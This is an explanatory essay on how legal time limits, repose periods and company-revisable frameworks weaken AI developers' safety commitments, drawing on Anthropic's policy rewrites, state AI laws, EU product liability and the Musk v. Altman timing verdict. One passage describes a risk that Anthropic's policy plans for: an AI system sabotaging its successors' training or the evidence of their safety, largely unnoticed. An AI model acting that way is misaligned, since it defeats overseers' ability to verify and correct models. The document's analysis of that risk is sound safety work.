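# How legal time limits weaken long-term AI safety commitments

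## What AI safety commitments exist, and how can they end?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's promise or legal duty to take or maintain a measure that reduces harm from AI. Examples include testing a model before release, protecting it from theft, reporting to a public authority, and halting development if a model proves too dangerous. The large developers began making such promises publicly in 2023, and several legislatures have since turned parts of them into law. Some of the harm may appear years after the promise. Lawyers call responsibility for such delayed harm long-tail liability, and they know from asbestos and polluted land cases that the right to enforce an old duty may expire before anyone needs it.

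Five kinds of time limit can weaken a long-term commitment. If a builder guarantees the roof of a new house and it leaks, the owner must sue within a limitation period, a number of years that normally starts at accrual, when the claim comes into being. Under a discovery rule, the period starts only when the owner knew, or should have known, of the bad work. A statute, a court or an agreement between the parties can also pause the clock, which lawyers call tolling. A statute of repose is stricter because it sets a final cut-off counted from the builder's own act, such as handing over the house, so an owner whose roof first leaks after the cut-off never has a claim. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If a town's rule on roof inspections lapses this way, the inspector can no longer order repairs. Vesting is the point at which a conditional right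 becomes the holder's own. A bonus that vests only if the roof holds for three years gives the foreman a reason to care about leaks, but only for those three years. Standing is the legal right of a particular person or body to bring a particular claim. If the guarantee covers only the first buyer, the next family to buy the house cannot sue on it.

All of this assumes that the builder cannot reword the guarantee. AI developers can often reword their promises, and for many of those promises, this ability matters more than any deadline.

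### What makes a commitment binding

Voluntary pledges have the least legal force. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that quietly dropped the audits would risk its reputation, and perhaps the tougher federal "laws or regulations" the text vaguely mentions, but nobody could sue it for breaching the accord alone.

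A company safety framework is a longer document in which a developer sets out which model capabilities would require which precautions. It constrains the company more than a pledge does because staff follow it and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. But it is still the company's own document, and its legal force depends on whether some other body of law applies to it.

Statutory duties come from a legislature, so a company cannot release itself from them. Corporate charters constrain a company through its own governance. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Such a charter can outlast any particular policy, but it governs how directors make decisions and seldom requires a specific safeguard.

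Agreements with public authorities vary most in strength. Among the firmest are the October 2025 terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Among the weakest are testing agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body, examine models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing these in 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The executive order that followed in June 2026 kept such access voluntary.

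The same safeguard can appear in several of these forms. The White House accord, Anthropic's framework and an Illinois bill all include outside evaluation, but only the bill would make missing an evaluation a breach of law.

### Pledges with no deadline

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first pledges in the series, which were voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and disclosure. The pledges had no end date. Unusually, the companies intended them to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

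That condition is hard to apply, though it sounds more durable than a fixed term. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. California and the EU have passed laws that overlap with parts of the commitments, but the companies never settled whether a state or foreign law would count, or who would decide. In practice the commitments faded without formally ending. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still cited them in May 2025, stating that the company's framework "helps satisfy" them. By then the administration that had collected the commitments had left office, its fact sheet was on an archive site, and its successor had shifted federal policy toward deregulation.

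At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies made a second round of commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories and cites an outside tracker that graded how well they had kept their promises. Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, but no authority had the power to act on the grades.

The frameworks that came out of these rounds allow companies to weaken their commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change. Google DeepMind described its Frontier Safety Framework as exploratory when it introduced it in May 2024, and expected to revise it as the company's understanding improved.

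Anthropic's revision clause is the most explicit about procedure. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the company also briefs on its risk reports. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences. The clause requires no notice period and no consent from anyone outside the company, and it does not give the Trust a veto.

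Anthropic has used the power often, issuing nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and the company gave reasons for them, but some made its commitments easier to meet. After it completed one round of model evaluations three days late, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the testing worse (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but a counterparty to a contract would have had a chance to dispute it.

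### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

The version of February 24, 2026 went much further. The original policy sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Even then the wording was a little indirect, since the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* says the system "implicitly" requires a temporary pause in training. In version 2.2, Anthropic more plainly described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

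Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declined to commit to the more demanding industry list unilaterally. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated targets that the company calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It promises either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures.

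An appendix still contains conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their standard, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when many people would most want somebody to stop. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

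In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

- Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
- Washington had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

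These rested on a collective-action argument that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace of development. Anthropic was blunter in its statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Critics mostly objected that people had relied on the policy. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times, and had invited outsiders to hold the company accountable. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document,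 and that an impossible promise protects nobody. Both sides have a point, but a contract claim would depend on the narrower question of who had relied on the promise and what they had given in return. Job candidates, customers and rival companies may all have acted on the pause commitment, but few of them would have a contract that mentioned it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least security against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Version 3.4 makes security of roughly that strength a recommendation to the industry, while the company's own plan lists ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal development and an externally reviewed risk report. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its revised threshold for acceleration. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from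 Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the cynical reading of the rewrite. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's recent steps as voluntary ones "which we hope to formalize over time" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's policy page still listed July's version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose to end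 it.

Some commitments end because they have been met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company retired a roadmap goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards because it had met the goal almost three months early.

### When a published promise becomes a duty

Legislatures have mostly written into law what the larger companies were already doing. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found four elements in all of them: a written safety framework, publication of that framework in some form, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill with a tougher requirement, that developers be able to shut a model down, and no later state bill in the comparison included it.

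The laws passed in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and also requires an outside audit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet those duties.

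| Instrument | Maximum penalty | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $3 million for a repeat violation | Passed by the legislature; awaiting signature in June 2026 | Compulsory |
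| EU code of practice | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary code; the Act's duties have applied since August 2025 | Required, with exceptions |

The source for the state penalties is the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which also describes a federal draft that would suspend such state laws for three years. A million-dollar fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap the daily penalty for a continuing violation. The attorney general brings the case in California and New York, and the European Commission enforces the Act in the EU through its AI Office.

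Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework commits a violation, so the attorney general can enforce the framework without having to show that anyone relied on it or suffered harm. But the company still writes the framework and decides how long each version stays in force. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, and the Forum found similar terms in New York and Illinois. A developer can therefore drop an inconvenient safeguard by amending its framework before it acts. It risks enforcement if it acts before amending the framework or hides the change.

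California's SB 53 may also not apply to promises that appear only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps that policy voluntary and handles its SB 53 obligations through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework.

The EU arrangement has a firmer legal basis. A company may leave the code of practice, and signatories revise their own frameworks under it, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Those duties are broadly worded, however, so without the code a regulator would have to argue from general terms about what adequate risk reduction means for a particular model.

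### How far off the harm may be

The importance of time limits depends partly on when serious harm would occur, and informed people disagree widely about that. Amodei calls the present the "most treacherous stretch" and wants legal limits on the speed of AI development. If he is right, most claims would arise within a few years of the conduct, before ordinary limitation periods expired, and hurried revisions would threaten commitments more than time limits would. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will unfold over decades. On that timetable, a promise made today would have to survive several changes of management and government before anyone tested it, and a statute of repose could end a claim before the injury occurred.

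Harm can also occur early but be discovered late, whichever view of the timetable is correct. Anthropic's policy, for example, plans for the danger that an AI system carries out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", such as by tampering with how its successors are trained or with the evidence about their safety. The company adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. A stolen model poses a similar problem, since the thief may wait years before using it.

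State laws on frontier AI are poorly suited to harm that accumulates slowly, because they define catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage from a single incident. Evidence may also be lost over time. According to CSIS, developers must generally keep their compliance records for the life of a model plus five years, and the EU Act requires ten. A claimant who discovered the wrong in year twenty might still be able to sue under a generous discovery rule but have no documents to prove the claim.

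## How long does anyone have to sue over a broken commitment?

California, home to most of the leading American AI developers, generally allows four years to sue on a written contract, and two years to sue on an unwritten one or for a personal injury. When the period starts often matters more than how long it lasts, because a company may drop a safeguard years before anyone gets hurt.

### What starts the clock

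The time limit for suing generally starts when a claim accrues, which happens on "the occurrence of the last element essential to the cause of action". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took that rule from the California Supreme Court in a January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman* (on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The elements depend on the kind of claim. A negligence claim requires an injury, so the period normally cannot start before the injury happens. A contract claim is usually complete as soon as one side breaks its promise, even if the loss comes much later.

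Suppose that in 2027 a developer signs a contract with a hospital promising to protect its model against theft to a stated standard. In 2028 the developer drops the standard to save money, and the hospital finds out. In 2034 a thief exploits the weaker security to steal the model and uses it to shut down the hospital's equipment, injuring a patient. The hospital's claim for breach of contract, which would have been easier to prove than negligence, expired in 2032. The patient has until 2036 to sue for negligence, but never had a contract with the developer, and so must prove that the developer owed patients a duty of care and that the weaker security caused the injury.

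The hospital could have sued between 2028 and 2032, but it had little reason to. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so a court might have awarded only token damages. The hospital could have asked for an order restoring the old standard, but judges are reluctant to supervise technical work for years, and few customers want to pay lawyers to fight their own supplier. The right to enforce a promise meant to prevent a distant harm can therefore expire before the missing safeguard hurts anyone.

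Companies that want to challenge a safety rule may have longer to sue. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the six-year period for challenging a federal regulation starts when the regulation first injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. A truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. By the same reasoning, a developer founded in 2035 could challenge a federal safety rule issued in 2028, even though the hospital's contract claim would have expired in 2032.

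### Suspicion, pauses and fresh breaches

The discovery rule gives more time to people who could not have known of the wrong. California's fraud statute, for example, allows three years from discovery of the facts. The courts apply the rule more sparingly to ordinary contracts, mostly where one side could break its promise without the other seeing. A secret cut in security would probably qualify, so the hospital might have had longer to sue if the developer had kept quiet.

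The period for suing can start before a claimant knows all the facts. It starts once they know enough that a reasonable person would investigate, whether or not they do. Lawyers call this inquiry notice. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES in pregnancy suspected by 1978 that its makers had wronged her, but she did not know which company had made her mother's pills. She sued in 1981. The California Supreme Court held that her suspicion had started the period, which was then one year, and that she was too late. A victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack who suspects a careless developer, but cannot tell whose model the attacker used, would be in much the same position.

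Statutes commonly pause the time limit for children, courts may pause it when a defendant has hidden the wrong, and two sides who are negotiating can agree to pause it. In the federal courts, filing a class action also pauses the limit for each member's own claim. But in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that members could not use the extra time to start a second class action. If an AI failure cost a million people $50 each and the first class action failed on a procedural point, they might all be left with claims that nobody could afford to bring alone.

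Continuous accrual applies to recurring duties. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the owner of a copying business had noticed by 2002 that Canon was charging for test copies, but he did not sue until 2008. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead because each bill was a new wrong with its own four-year period, though he could recover only for bills from the four years before he sued. A commitment to test every new model, or to publish a risk report every six months, is much like a monthly bill because each missed test or report would be a new breach. A single promise to remain a certain kind of organization is much harder to divide into separate breaches, as Elon Musk found.

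### The facts of *Musk v. Altman*

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million. Some of this came in quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million of it paid for office space until September 2020. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI replied that the donations were unconditional.

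Most of the chronology below comes from the January 2026 order, and neither side disputed that the documents behind it existed.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What Musk heard or said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Its founders argued over whether to add a for-profit company | Musk threatened to stop funding a "startup"; Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" |
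| August 2018 | It drafted terms for a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP | Altman sent Musk the draft and got no reply |
| March 2019 | It announced OpenAI LP, with capped returns for investors | Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | It agreed to a $1 billion investment from Microsoft | Microsoft announced the deal publicly |
| September 2020 | Press reports described an exclusive Microsoft license for its GPT-3 model | Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
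| March 2021 | It took another $2 billion from Microsoft | Musk later said this deal had not troubled him |
| January 2023 | It agreed to a further $10 billion from Microsoft | Musk said this deal revealed the breach |

Three claims remained at trial. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for a specific charitable purpose. He also accused them and OpenAI's for-profit company of unjust enrichment, meaning they had kept a benefit they ought to return. Finally, he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. The judge had already ruled that Musk, as a donor, could sue.

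The judge told the jury to apply a three-year limit to the trust claims and a two-year limit to unjust enrichment, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 5, 2021 for breach of trust and August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment. He did not add Microsoft until November 14, 2024, so the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 14, 2021. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before its cut-off date that he had it.

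### Did gradual change hide the breach?

Musk argued, with reasonable evidence, that OpenAI had changed gradually and that no early step had looked like a betrayal. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors in the new for-profit arm "should never expect a profit". But their returns were capped at more than $250 billion, and OpenAI moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into the for-profit arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either fact. A Microsoft executive who saw OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018 wondered in an email whether its big donors knew about them.

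At trial Musk explained why he had not sued earlier. He considered the 2019 arm compatible with a nonprofit because its returns were capped, and in 2020 Altman reassured him, as Finet reports in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the $10 billion deal was "a horse of a different color". The January order records Musk as claiming to have discovered the wrong in 2023, while Finet puts the discovery in 2022, when OpenAI was preparing the deal. The difference could have mattered for the unjust enrichment claim, where the cut-off fell in August 2022.

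OpenAI answered that Musk had plenty of warning. He testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments. He then received the draft terms, the draft announcement and the public news of the Microsoft investment. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited the "captured" post, which came more than a year before Microsoft's cut-off date. I think OpenAI had the better argument on inquiry notice, because somebody who publicly says that a charity has been captured has good reason to ask what has happened to its assets.

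That last judgment rests more on the post than on Musk's suspicion in 2017. In January, the judge had refused to treat the testimony about 2017 as conclusive, because Altman and Brockman had kept reassuring Musk after he voiced his doubts. A defendant who reassures a suspicious claimant has a weaker argument that the claimant should have kept investigating. Brockman's private notes from November 2017 also suggest that the reassurance may not have been sincere. He wrote that a promise to remain a nonprofit would be "a lie" if the founders were setting up a for-profit company three months later.

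Both sides were in an awkward position. OpenAI had to argue that Musk should have noticed a breach that it said never happened, while Musk had to argue that he had not learned of any wrongdoing from deals he had publicly complained about. His best argument was that the 2023 deal was a separate breach because it removed the caps on investors' profits. Earlier warnings about other deals would then have mattered less, much as Canon's old bills did not protect its new ones from a lawsuit. But much of his evidence of wrongdoing was older, and the more convincing it was, the earlier the breach appeared to have happened. For example, Molo argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019, as WNYC reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

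Anyone trying to enforce a long-term safety commitment could face the same problem. OpenAI could have answered a suit in March 2019 by citing its public statement that the new arm would put its mission ahead of investors' returns, and the suit might well have failed as premature. By 2023 the change was much clearer, but its first steps were four years old. A developer that weakened a safeguard a little each year could put its customers in the same position, even if it didn't intend to.

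### The verdict and the appeal

Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, expected the timing questions to be hard. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found unanimously, in less than two hours, that both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim were filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow it, but she adopted its finding at once and dismissed the case from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it.

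The dismissal ended a hearing on remedies that had begun that morning (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). At the hearing, an expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on their form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether anyone had breached it. They also didn't reach two further defenses that Chakraborty describes in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. One was laches, which lets a court reject a claim when unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant, and the other was that Musk's own misconduct should bar the claims.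 The form told jurors who had answered yes to the first two timing questions to skip everything else, so they never considered Microsoft's separate cut-off date, although several reports said they had also found the Microsoft claim too late.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome "substantive" rather than technical. He was right insofar as the jury made a factual finding about what Musk knew or should have known. But he also said the jury had confirmed that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", and neither of the jury's two answers was about that. Philanthropy Roundtable, in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, regrets that the case left the law on donors' intentions unsettled. The case had offered a rare test of whether an agreement among a nonprofit's founders, rather than a formal gift agreement, can control how the nonprofit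 uses its money. Many early promises about AI safety take much the same form, in emails and blog posts.

Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026)). The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when a limitation period ran out is a question of fact (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Appeals courts seldom reopen such findings. The law professor Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought a successful appeal unlikely. An argument that the judge misstated the law of accrual to the jury would probably have a better chance than one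 about the evidence.

*OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on November 26, 2026, recounted the May defeat and reported that a separate antitrust case by Musk's companies against OpenAI would go to trial in Texas in March 2027. It mentioned no ruling on the appeal, so the May result appears to stand.

### Does publishing a change start the clock?

OpenAI's disclosures helped it win against Musk. Each draft and announcement that Altman sent him was evidence, years later, that Musk should have acted sooner. SB 53's 30-day publication rule and Anthropic's log of policy changes create a similar record for safety commitments. A customer with an enforceable promise would find it hard to claim ignorance of a dated public notice, so publishing a change can start the limitation period sooner than keeping it secret would.

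Many safety policies can be revised without starting the time limit for suing, because the company has reserved the right to revise them and so breaks no promise. Even when a promise is binding, announcing that you will break it is different from breaking it. In *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that the time limit on an employee's claim ran from the day he lost his job, not from the earlier day when his employer told him he would lose it. If a customer's contract had included Anthropic's old commitment to pause, the period would arguably have started when Anthropic went ahead with a model that the commitment should have stopped, not on February 24, 2026, when it published the version without that commitment. In either case, the period for a later victim's injury claim would normally start only when the injury occurred.

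A vague notice is more troubling because it might be enough to put readers on inquiry without telling them what changed. Musk called OpenAI's public disclosures "bare bones", and a changelog might say only that a company has "updated its security standard". The doctrine is based on the assumption that people who become suspicious can find out more. Musk could email Altman, and one of his employees, Shivon Zilis, sat on OpenAI's board. A hospital has no such access, and a member of the public has even fewer ways to find out. Courts would do better to hold that a notice does not start the period if it is too vague for an outsider to work out what a company has dropped.

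On balance, publication still protects the public. A longer period to sue does little for people who never learn of the breach, and a company that wants the legal benefit of early notice has a reason to disclose early and in detail. But someone with the power to sue, which for a framework published under SB 53 means the attorney general, has to read the notice and act on it within a few years.

### The attorney general's ten years

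The attorney general may also have much longer than a donor to protect charitable assets. California Government Code section 12596 appears to give the office ten years from accrual to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. If the claim accrued when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, the state would have until March 2029 to sue. On that reading, the state would still have had time in August 2024 to bring the kind of claim that Musk brought too late.

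There are good reasons for the difference. A donor knows what he gave and why, and can be expected to watch what happens to it. A charity's intended beneficiaries are often the general public, who may not know that anything is wrong and usually cannot sue. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits. The extra seven years let a public official step in when a private claimant has waited too long or turns out to be a business rival with mixed motives.

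But the extra time doesn't help if the attorney general decides not to sue. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in April 2025 and instead agreed on terms with OpenAI that October. The section also covers only charitable property, so it is relevant to OpenAI's foundation but not to ordinary companies such as Google, or to a public benefit corporation that has never held charitable assets. Nor would it help the state collect a penalty under SB 53, because a penalty claim needs its own limitation rule. Finally, the ten-year limit could expire before some harms appear. If a company misused charitable assets in 2027 and the consequences appeared only in 2040, the state would need the discovery rule or some other extension to bring a claim.

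### Do the reasons for limitation periods hold for AI?

Legislatures set limitation periods partly because evidence decays. Witnesses die or forget, papers disappear, and a defendant may no longer be able to prove that it behaved properly. This was less of a problem than usual in *Musk v. Altman*, because the jury could read the founders' emails and private notes from 2017, almost nine years after they were written. The witnesses disagreed about what those documents meant, but they would probably have disagreed at a trial in 2019 too.

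Technical evidence about an AI system is more fragile. To show in 2036 that a safeguard was inadequate in 2028, a claimant might need the model, the safeguard as it then worked, the test results, and enough of the old software to run everything again. Unlike memory, this evidence does not fade on its own, and storing a finished model costs very little compared with training it. The evidence therefore tends to disappear because a company, often the likely defendant, deletes it or lets the supporting software lapse. A short limitation period is a poor solution because it bars the claim over lost evidence that the defendant could have preserved. A duty to keep records addresses the problem more directly.

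Existing duties to keep records can end before the longest periods for suing do. California's SB 53 requires a developer that publishes a redacted document to keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to keep safety records for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. Even under that longer rule, a developer that retired a model after two years could discard its records after seven, leaving a public authority that had ten years to sue with little evidence during the last three.

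Limitation periods also let people rely on existing arrangements. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had put more than $100 billion into OpenAI, employees held valuable shares, and the company was preparing for a stock market listing. Unwinding its structure would have hurt many people who had no part in the conversations of 2017. This is a serious argument against very late claims for enormous remedies, but a much weaker one against an order requiring a company to resume a test it promised to run, which mainly costs the company money it had agreed to spend. Limitation periods bar both kinds of claim. Under laches, a court can treat them differently because it considers what harm the delay has done.

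Savitt gave a third reason outside the courthouse when he accused Musk of holding back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued, so the accusation was at least plausible. The same accusation would be absurd against a patient injured by a model whose maker had secretly weakened its security years earlier. The discovery rule exists for such patients, but it helps them only if the legislature has not also set a fixed cut-off.

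## Can the right to sue end before the harm appears?

A statute of repose can end a claim before anyone is hurt, because the time limit starts when the defendant acts, usually by selling the product. Texas generally bars product liability claims 15 years after the sale, and Tennessee generally does so after 10. California has no general statute of repose for products.

The discovery rule cannot extend a repose period because it only postpones accrual, and a repose period does not depend on accrual. Suppose a state gives victims two years from discovery to sue but also sets a ten-year repose period. Someone injured in year five who learns the cause in year nine has one year left to sue instead of two, and someone injured in year eleven never has a claim.

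Courts also refuse to pause repose periods in most situations where they would pause a limitation period, as the US Supreme Court explained in *CTS v. Waldburger* (2014), a case about polluted well water. In *CalPERS v. ANZ Securities* (2017), a pension fund left a class action to sue on its own. Filing the class action would have paused a limitation period, but it did not pause the three-year repose period, so the fund lost its claim.

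Legislatures can write exceptions, however. Texas makes one for diseases that take longer than 15 years to appear. It also extends the time to sue when a product's maker has promised in writing that the product will be safe for longer than 15 years.

### The European Union's two clocks

The most important repose period for AI is in the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every reasonable care. Lawyers used to dispute whether software counted as a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The directive settles this by including software, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, specify that this covers cloud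 services and that AI providers are manufacturers. Models already on sale stay under the old directive of 1985, which has a ten-year cut-off and no extension for injuries that appear slowly.

A victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. This is more generous than the California rule in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly*, where the period started even though the claimant did not know which company had made the pills her mother took.

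The second time limit is the repose period, termed an expiry period in the directive. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years after if the victim could not sue within those ten years because of "the latency of a personal injury". The directive preserves national rules on pausing the three-year period but has no such provision for the expiry period, which a victim can stop only by suing. A company that hid a defect for ten years would therefore seem to escape liability under the directive, though the victim might still have a fraud claim under national law.

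The cut-off fits awkwardly with another part of the directive. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale, including those caused by a missing security update. Yet a manufacturer that neglects a known weakness is liable if a customer is hurt in year nine but not in year eleven, even if it is still running the same model and neglecting the same weakness.

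Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for work, or the loss of private data. The hospital in the earlier example could not recover the cost of its equipment, and most losses from a large cyberattack on businesses would not be covered either. Injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health, which could matter for people who used an AI companion as children and became ill much later.

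Victims who miss the cut-off keep any claims they have under national contract or negligence law. In Germany, for example, an injured person can generally sue for negligence until 30 years after the careless act, though a shorter limit applies once they know of the claim. But they must prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the evidence is old and technical.

### When does an updated model become a new product?

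The ten years start again if someone substantially modifies the product, because the EU then treats it as a new one. Developers often change their hosted models, so which changes count as substantial matters a great deal.

Where product safety law already defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. The EU's AI Act has one for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Where no such definition exists, the change must meet both of these conditions:

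- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one, or increases the risk.

A security patch would normally fail the second condition, which is sensible because developers should not face longer liability for making a model safer. Giving a chatbot control of its users' bank accounts would probably meet both. Removing a safeguard from a live model is a harder case because it increases the risk, but the developer could argue that the model's performance, purpose and type are the same as before. Dropping a safety commitment might therefore not restart the time limit.

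A developer could also exploit the word "foresee" by writing an initial risk assessment so broad that it anticipates years of new capabilities, then arguing that no later change was unforeseen. Courts could prevent this by asking whether the developer had assessed the particular change or had only said that changes were likely.

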